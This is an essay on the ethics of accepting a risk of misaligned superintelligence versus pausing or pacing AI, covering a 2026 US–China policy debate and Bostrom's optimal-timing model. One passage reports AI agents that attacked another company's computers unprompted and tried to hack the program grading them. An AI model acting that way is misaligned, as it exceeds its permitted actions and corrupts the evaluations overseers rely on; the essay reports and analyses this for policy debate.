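# Accepting the Risk of Misaligned Superintelligence or Negotiating a Pause, and the Ethics of Imposing That Risk on Others

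## What is the choice, and who faces it?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying to, and some of their own staff think the attempt could kill everyone. The companies can carry on, slow down or stop, and the governments of the United States and China can influence which they do. So a fairly small number of executives and officials decide whether to take a risk that everyone else shares, including people who have never used a chatbot.

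The fear is mostly about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend and would reject. In a weak system this is a nuisance, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to pursue its goals despite human resistance. The feared catastrophe is that it kills humanity or permanently disempowers it (people survive, but never again decide their own future). The catastrophe probability is the chance of this happening. The chance that a given system is misaligned could be much higher, since a misaligned system may be too weak to do much damage or someone may catch it in time.

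In September 2026 the White House said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials who talk about "SI" therefore usually mean AI of any kind, not superintelligence specifically.

### Pausing, pacing and banning

A pause is an agreed or legally required halt to training or deploying the most capable AI systems. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. People often confuse the two. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not adding a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour until someone knows how to switch the engine off. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a long commentary on the debate, alongside the policy writer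 Dean Ball. Ball favours pacing, by which he means a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI advancing much faster than it does today.

A permanent ban differs from both because it applies to a kind of system and has no end date. The main American proposal, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September 2026, combines a ban with a pause. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. The definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive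 ability, and also any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, so a system with one very dangerous ability might be banned even if it were mediocre at everything else.

### Why anyone expects a catastrophe, and how likely they think it is

Companies make these systems by training them, and it is much easier to test how a trained system behaves than to find out what it is aiming at. This would matter less if people had time to study each model before the next one arrived, but the companies believe they are close to automating AI research, with AI systems building their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. According to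 Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Even that would be far short of extinction. The incident is decent evidence that misalignment happens in practice, but a catastrophe would depend on capabilities continuing to grow faster than people's ability to control them.

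Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, is one of the few people worried about this who have put a number on it. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, explaining why he signed a public letter on pacing, Thomas gives about a 40% chance of an outcome "around as bad as human extinction or worse" and another 30% chance of a future that contains some good things but achieves less than a twentieth of what a truly great one would. He calls these figures "very approximate vibes" that change from day to day. The 40% differs slightly from the probability of catastrophe as defined above. It includes fates worse than extinction, and because Thomas does not say that misalignment must be the cause, it might include a war or an engineered plague that people started with AI's help.

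Others describe the odds in words, usually with a condition. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below one half. Mowshowitz thinks humanity is "probably toast" if progress accelerates as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects, so that each day brings at least as much improvement as three to six months used to. Ball thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well given "even moderate prudence". These people chose to speak up, and most of them support slowing down, so their views are weak evidence of what the average AI researcher believes.

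In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the whole exercise, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that they can make it very small with the right choices. The first claim is surely right, and it explains some of the spread in estimates, since Scholz is describing the current path, while Amodei is describing a world in which companies and governments mostly do their jobs. But someone deciding whether to build still has to ask how likely a catastrophe is given the care that people will really take, not the care they could take. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the happy outcome more than he argues for it.

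### The slowdown debate, July to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the campaign to slow AI down belonged mainly to sceptics, academics and people opposed to data centres near their homes. That changed on 28 July, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 2 August, Willison (2026) was reporting 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI. They wanted the ability to slow down later, though many readers thought they were demanding a slowdown now. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that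 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

After the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to demand an immediate pause, quoting their own companies' promises. OpenAI, for instance, had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of models that reached a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. It had just invoked that threshold for a new model, Astra, and locked it down, though Mowshowitz reports that Altman still meant to release it soon. On 3 September Sanders floated a ban on superintelligence, arguing that "Big Tech oligarchs"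 should not get to decide what becomes of humanity (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI's threat to humanity. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already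 backed the ability to slow down by July, according to a signatory of the employees' letter. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a bid to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

President Trump was unmoved, saying before a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The summit did produce a channel for AI safety and a promise of regular talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. But on 26 September, Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared predictions of disaster from AI to global warming and the Russia investigation, "all of these different hoaxes", and said that people calling for brakes wanted to stop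 America's progress while it was far ahead of China, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they settled don't match well. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state account, reported that Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The most concrete description came a day later from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in AsiaOne's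 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding is some distance from a pause, because it restricts one use of AI and leaves the pace of development alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei had ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He put bans on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI as the easiest to reach, testing models before release as harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as harder still. The Shenzhen understanding would belong near the easy end of that ranking. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead.

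Amodei's second essay, also from November, turned the plan into an outline for American law. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way of pacing the most advanced models. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, replying on 2 December, supported much of the legislation but thought the safety standard Anthropic wants its rivals to copy was "woefully inadequate". No pause is in force. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress when it appeared, and the Republicans have since lost seats in the midterm elections. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

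### Four positions

These people disagree about at least four separate questions, and they often answer one when they mean to answer another. Sorting them into those who want to slow down and those who don't hides most of that disagreement.

Some people think the risk is negligible. Trump's talk of hoaxes is the blunt version of this view. Others hold a more careful version because they expect AI to improve less than the companies predict. Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreement about AI policy comes down to how much AI will improve. People who think the risk is negligible aren't accepting a gamble, because they don't believe there is one.

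Others think the risk is real but worth taking. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people would also die because of a delay. But anyone who argues this way should say how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be to change their mind.

A third group thinks the risk is real but that no agreement can avoid it. They may think the gamble is terrible, but they argue that a company or country that declines it only hands the decision to someone less careful. Evidence that rivals would stop too, and that outsiders could check, would change their minds. Some people in the field already doubt that stopping only hands the decision to others. Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the danger is now so plain that if one company stopped,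 it would be easier for the others to stop.

And some think the risk is real and that no one may impose it. Sanders's remark about oligarchs suggests this view, as does a statement supporting the bill by Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti reports him saying that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". He accepts that it could turn out well, so better odds alone might not satisfy him.

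Only people who think the risk is worth taking and people who think it is unavoidable accept it. A person can fit more than one group. Amodei, for example, gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The first concerns what an agreement can achieve, and the second concerns whether the benefits justify the risk. The third matters most, since he adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this.

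The four positions depend on two questions. The first is whether the gamble is a good one, given what people stand to gain and lose. The second is who, if anyone, may take it on behalf of everybody else. Answering one doesn't settle the other. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will has wronged her even if the operation was her best chance, and a climber may be entitled to attempt a route that is a bad idea. When Amodei writes about curing diseases, he is mostly answering the first question, and when Sanders complains about oligarchs, he is answering the second.

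## Could a high risk of death from AI be worth taking for people alive today?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work did a lot to persuade people that superintelligence might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how high that risk can be before launching superintelligence stops being worth it, and when to launch, if all that matters is how long and how well people alive today will live. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best time is fairly soon, even if the launch has a large chance of killing everyone.

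This is a person-affecting view, meaning that it counts only effects on particular people, in this case those alive today. Bostrom doesn't claim that the view is correct, and he left future generations for later work. He also wrote before the summer's debate about slowing down. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) had already quoted his abstract in February.

People who fear superintelligence often compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette avoids the danger, while people alive today are already in danger without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody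 builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might live several more months without bypass surgery, or many years with it, but could die during the operation.

He's right that refusing the gamble isn't safe. But the heart patient has months to live and the average person has about 40 years, so the surgery analogy makes waiting look more dangerous than it is. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström prefers to compare the gamble to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car (*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, 2025). Most people would lose more by refusing than the taxi passenger, who loses almost nothing, and less than the heart patient, who loses nearly everything. Exactly how much they would lose depends on numbers that an analogy can't provide.

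### The break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a crude version of the choice, in which people launch superintelligence immediately or never. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median person is a little over 30.) He also supposes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once, while a successful one would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who faced that chance every year would live for another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

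Let x be the probability of failure. Launching gives each person a 1 − x chance of 1,400 more years and an x chance of none, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even risk, at which launching is exactly as good as never launching.

The general formula allows for other lifespans, and for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. A person who faces a constant yearly risk m lives for 1/m years on average, so life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ and life after a success is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

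x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the break-even risk is again 97%. It rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. Quality hardly matters here because the extra length of life alone already brings the break-even risk to 97%.

In these formulas, x is the probability of extinction and doesn't include permanent disempowerment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%. This follows only if the survivors have decent lives. Several readers objected that some outcomes are worse than death, and the formula is easy to adapt to such outcomes. If failure were as bad for each person as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would be 49%.

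The 97% also depends on the 1,400 years. Bostrom calculates that if success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. Discounting the future also lowers the break-even risk. Many economists give a benefit less weight the later it comes, and at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. The discount rate adds to the death rate in the formula, so m₀ becomes 0.055 and m₁ becomes about 0.031. The break-even risk is then about 44%, or about 72% if later life is twice as good. Bostrom doesn't report these figures, but they follow from his assumptions and agree with his tables.

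The 44% figure relies on the simplifying assumption that the yearly death rate is constant, which means that some people die next year and others live for another century. If everyone instead lived for exactly 40 more years, the break-even risk at the same 3% discount rate would be about 28%. For someone who values every year of their life equally, however distant, the break-even risk is still 97%, and there's a reasonable case for valuing years that way. But the argument then depends entirely on whether people would really live for 1,400 years.

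### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching aren't the only options. People could also wait until the launch is safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model the probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. If r is the continuous rate of that decline, the probability after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and the average person can expect this many more years of life:

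E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is the one that makes the total as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out at zero or below, the best choice is to launch at once.

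If the current risk is P, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as rP + m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − P). The left side is mostly the amount of risk that a year of safety work removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have worked. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while the chance of dying and missing a successful launch is little more than 1%, so waiting is clearly better. But each year of work removes less risk than the one before, and after 9.4 years the two sides are equal. Launching is then the better choice in the model, even though the risk is still about 19%.

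This explains why the best delay is usually short. If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, so people may as well launch superintelligence while they are alive to benefit. If it is very fast, the work is soon finished. Long delays are best only when the risk starts out very high and safety progress is slow but still worthwhile.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by adding the 3% discount rate and making life after the launch twice as good. He also gives extra years a diminishing value. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately, although someone who cared only about the expected number of years would be indifferent. He represents this with the function u(y) = y^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where y is the total amount of discounted, quality-adjusted life and γ measures how quickly additional life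 loses value. He sets γ at 0.26, based on research in health economics. The table below gives some of his results, each showing the best delay followed by the risk that remains at launch in brackets.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now (5%) | Launch now (20%) | Launch now (50%) | Never launch |
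| 1% | Launch now (5%) | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (48%) | 31.7 years (58%) |
| 10% | Launch now (5%) | 1.1 years (18%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 12.5 years (21%) |
| 50% | 4.4 months (4%) | 2.3 years (4%) | 3.6 years (4%) | 4.2 years (4%) |
| 90% | 7.2 months (1%) | 1.2 years (1%) | 1.6 years (1%) | 1.8 years (1%) |

The risks in brackets deserve at least as much attention as the delays. When safety work progresses quickly, a delay of a few years lowers the risk to a few percent. When it progresses slowly, the best choice in the model is to launch at a risk of 20% or even 50%, because waiting longer wouldn't reduce the risk enough.

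These delays are probably too short because the model assumes that 1/40 of people die each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, but the actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day). The model uses the right average remaining lifespan but has too many people dying early, since most people now alive will die decades from now. In the example above, where the risk falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate would make it worth waiting until the risk was about 6%, not 19%. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right stopping point is somewhere between the two.

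### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research might also speed up once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. The first lasts until someone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence). The second is a deliberate pause between building the system and deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work.

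In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of this phase and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that. If AGI were ready today with an initial risk of 50%, and the five-year rate were 5%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 26%. At an initial risk of 80% or more, the best pause would be 6.3 years. Pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. They are a poor guide to how long a real pause should last unless the assumed schedule is roughly right, and no data support it.

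The result is more surprising if people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take five years, with safety improving by 5% a year in the meantime, and the initial risk is 20% or 50%. The best plan is then to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule, because time spent with the real system improves safety more than time spent waiting for it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is almost the opposite of pacing.

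The plan assumes that the danger begins at launch, and that an AGI under study in a laboratory can't cause the catastrophe by itself. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted without instructions, is some reason to doubt this. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is close, perhaps because of new bioweapons or a war. If the yearly death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause gets shorter. For an initial risk of 20% with AGI ready now, it falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But if the danger comes from the unfinished AGI, rushing to build it also brings the danger forward, and the model doesn't include that effect.

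A final version adds safety tests. The decision-maker considers seven levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. With AGI five years away and safety improving by 5% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause and slightly raises the risk, because it lets people launch promising systems sooner. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a policy that responds to evidence instead of fixing a date in advance, but adds that this only works if the people in charge are willing to change their minds in response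 to the tests.

### How quickly extra life and extra wealth lose their value

Bostrom says that his results survive "substantial risk aversion", but the values of γ he uses for it are quite low. At 0.26, a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted, quality-adjusted life ahead of them. Bostrom says few people would take that gamble on a coin flip, and 40% isn't much more cautious. In the simple choice between launching now and never, without discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. A γ of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%, and as γ approaches 1 it falls towards zero. The studies Bostrom relies on imply values between about 0.15 and 0.35. They are the best evidence he has, but participants were presumably asked about lifespans they could imagine having, and someone's attitude to another decade may be a poor guide to their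 attitude to another millennium.

The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which considers wealth as well as survival. Jones imagines a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the paper, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of additional consumption declines.

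A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person consumes in it, and that AI will either make everyone ten times richer or kill them. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, the break-even risk of death is about 28%. If additional consumption loses value faster, with a γ of 2 in a formula like Bostrom's but applied to consumption, the break-even risk is 13%. With a γ of 3, it is about 8%. In the last two cases, making people even richer would raise the break-even risk only slightly. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most about 14%, because a person who already has plenty would gain little from having more and would lose everything by dying.

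Unlike greater wealth, longer life adds more of what the gamble puts at risk. Jones found that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. So a person who doesn't expect AI to extend their life has no reason to accept risks anywhere near as high as Bostrom's, even if they expect it to make them rich.

### Would the long lives arrive, and do people want them?

In the model, the yearly death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom gives no probability for this, although he thinks superintelligence would enormously speed up medicine. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves lifespans unchanged. Without discounting, the break-even risk is still 77%, because even a small chance of living 1,400 years raises life expectancy greatly. With a 3% discount rate, it drops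 to about 7%. Nobody knows the right probability, but a cautious person could reasonably choose a break-even risk at either end of that range.

Bostrom doubts that AI slightly short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, partly because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Similar delays could follow the launch of superintelligence. If everyone had to wait ten years for the treatments, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to about 31%. Superintelligence might well shorten the trials, but then perhaps weaker AI could too.

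Several readers complained in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. One of them pointed out that Bostrom modelled eight paths for safety research but never estimated the chance that this would happen. If people alive today had an even chance of living for 1,400 years without superintelligence, the undiscounted break-even risk would be 49%, not 97%. Amodei's hope that AI will soon cure most major diseases can support either side of the argument, since the more of this AI can do before it becomes superintelligent, the less people gain by going further.

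Bostrom does examine such a breakthrough. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as AGI was ready, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. He writes that if people merely became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, once the risk was minimal. In the discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but said that it has been slow so far. He said much the same about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thought current methods might already work, but almost nobody signs up. He offered no probabilities, so the critics are right that the most important alternative to his gamble is missing from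 his main results.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that people want vastly longer lives. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. This is a guess, and people often say they don't want things that they later take when offered. His stronger argument is that overruling people's stated preferences to lengthen their lives would be paternalistic. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

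Bostrom's evidence is about much shorter periods. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives had expected them to give up more. This is good evidence that old and ill people value their lives more than others assume, but it doesn't show whether they would risk their lives for an extra thousand years. If anything, it suggests that people are reluctant to give up the time they already have.

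Some people think that a life of about seventy years is complete and that living longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best timeline significantly longer. He rejects it because he suspects that people are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. His explanation seems plausible for the first few extra decades, but it's harder to be confident that people would still value more life after many centuries.

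### What Bostrom says the model is for

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected more broadly that ordinary people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. He also expected people to quote the paper as vague support for speeding up, whatever its caveats. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible ethical outlook, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. He argued that concern for one's children, which favours waiting, is offset by concern for one's parents, which favours hurrying. He added that most people already rely on devices and institutions they don't understand, and that AI could explain things better. He didn't address the wish for the world not to end, which he left for the analysis he hasn't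 written. He conceded that Kulveit was probably right about how people would use the paper.

Another reader asked about a deal in which 97% of people die for certain and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The expected years per person are the same as in a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, so the two are equally good under the simple model. The reader thought almost everyone would find the deal horrifying, and that the launch is worse because it might leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same.

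That is a fair answer, but it implies that life expectancy can't settle whether to launch, since two choices can offer everyone the same life expectancy and still differ this much morally. Bostrom accepts this. He says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the launch date and partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The models do establish the narrower claim that someone who cares only about the length and quality of the lives of people alive today, and who expects superintelligence to extend those lives enormously, should accept a much higher risk than most people would guess.

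### One launch or many

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson arrived at a far lower number. In 2023 he proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and he put his own at 2%. As Häggström describes it, Aaronson reasoned that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten to wipe it out. On that reasoning alone, a 2% risk from AI breaks even if AI would lower the risk of extinction from everything else by 2 percentage points. This leaves out the 170,000 daily deaths, which is one reason his figure is so much lower than Bostrom's. Häggström doesn't give a Faust parameter of his own, but he says it's well below the current risk, which he puts in double digits.

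A threshold like this is dangerous if a company applies it to each new model separately. Häggström points out that if 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next one too, and for every release by every rival. If each release carries a 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe over 35 releases is about 51% (1 − 0.98^35). To keep the total at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

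This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent. Successive models often resemble one another, so surviving one release is some evidence that a slightly better model is also safe, and the real total could be well below 51%. That evidence is weaker when a new model can do things that no earlier one could. Aaronson was also talking about AI development as a whole, so the mistake is made by those who apply his number to a single product.

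Bostrom's model has only one launch. He acknowledges that superintelligence might arrive through many small steps, and he expects his reasoning to still apply. But after the first successful launch, people would have more to lose. Today a 2% risk of death reduces the average person's life expectancy by less than ten months. If they had 1,400 years ahead of them, the same risk would reduce it by 28 years, so someone who accepted Bostrom's argument for the first launch would need a much better reason to accept a second.

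## Does the answer change if future generations count?

If a launch kills everyone, about eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and on a person-affecting view that is the whole loss. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives count too. This usually reverses the case for haste, because everyone alive today will probably die within a century or so without superintelligence, but humanity could last for millions of years.

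The classic argument for putting safety first comes from Bostrom himself, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling them.

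Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay in using them would lose far less than extinction would. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1% of that time, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing everything. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

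This assumes that value adds up across people and that later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could still hold with some discounting of the future, but the 3% annual rate in his 2026 model would change it a great deal. A year's delay would then reduce the future's value by about 3%, so if the risk is 50%, a year of safety work would have to lower it by about 1.5 percentage points to make up for the delay. Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting because they don't think someone's happiness matters less if they are born later.

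The 2003 paper also considers what follows if only existing people count. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which makes preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern". If some of them might live that long, they need the technology to arrive before they die. Someone who counts only existing people must therefore weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. The 2026 model quantifies this trade-off, so it is consistent with the 2003 paper.

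Häggström is still angry about the order of Bostrom's work. Bostrom had meant to cover both views in one paper, but his online introduction to it says that the impersonal half "might never get done". Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones to a future that might never come. The complaint is fair, but it concerns Bostrom's priorities rather than his model.

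### The last 1%

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for a very long time. He guessed that most people would think the opposite.

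His argument holds even if humanity never leaves Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. One percent of that is 5 trillion, or about 600 times the number of people alive now. Parfit's comparison also helps explain why it was wrong to treat a 97% risk of extinction as equivalent to a deal in which 97% of people die for certain. The deal leaves about 250 million survivors, who could have descendants.

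The usual objection is that people who never exist aren't deprived of anything. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post in favour of building AGI, calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He gives not existing a value of zero, not a negative one. He notes that the smallest change in the timing of a conception produces a different person. A decision to launch early or late would therefore change who is born, so hardly any future person could complain that it had made them worse off.

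The point about timing is right, so a person-affecting view leaves out nearly everyone who isn't alive yet. The other two points are weaker. Someone who holds the impersonal view can agree that not existing is worth zero and still think a happy life is worth more. The fact that people will die anyway doesn't justify bringing their deaths forward, any more than it justifies murder. Decker argues that death can't matter to the dead, but if so, it's hard to see why people should risk anything to build a machine that postpones it.

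Miserable lives are also a problem for a person-affecting view. Most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but agony. If that person's suffering is a reason not to create them, it's natural to ask why another person's happiness is no reason at all to create them.

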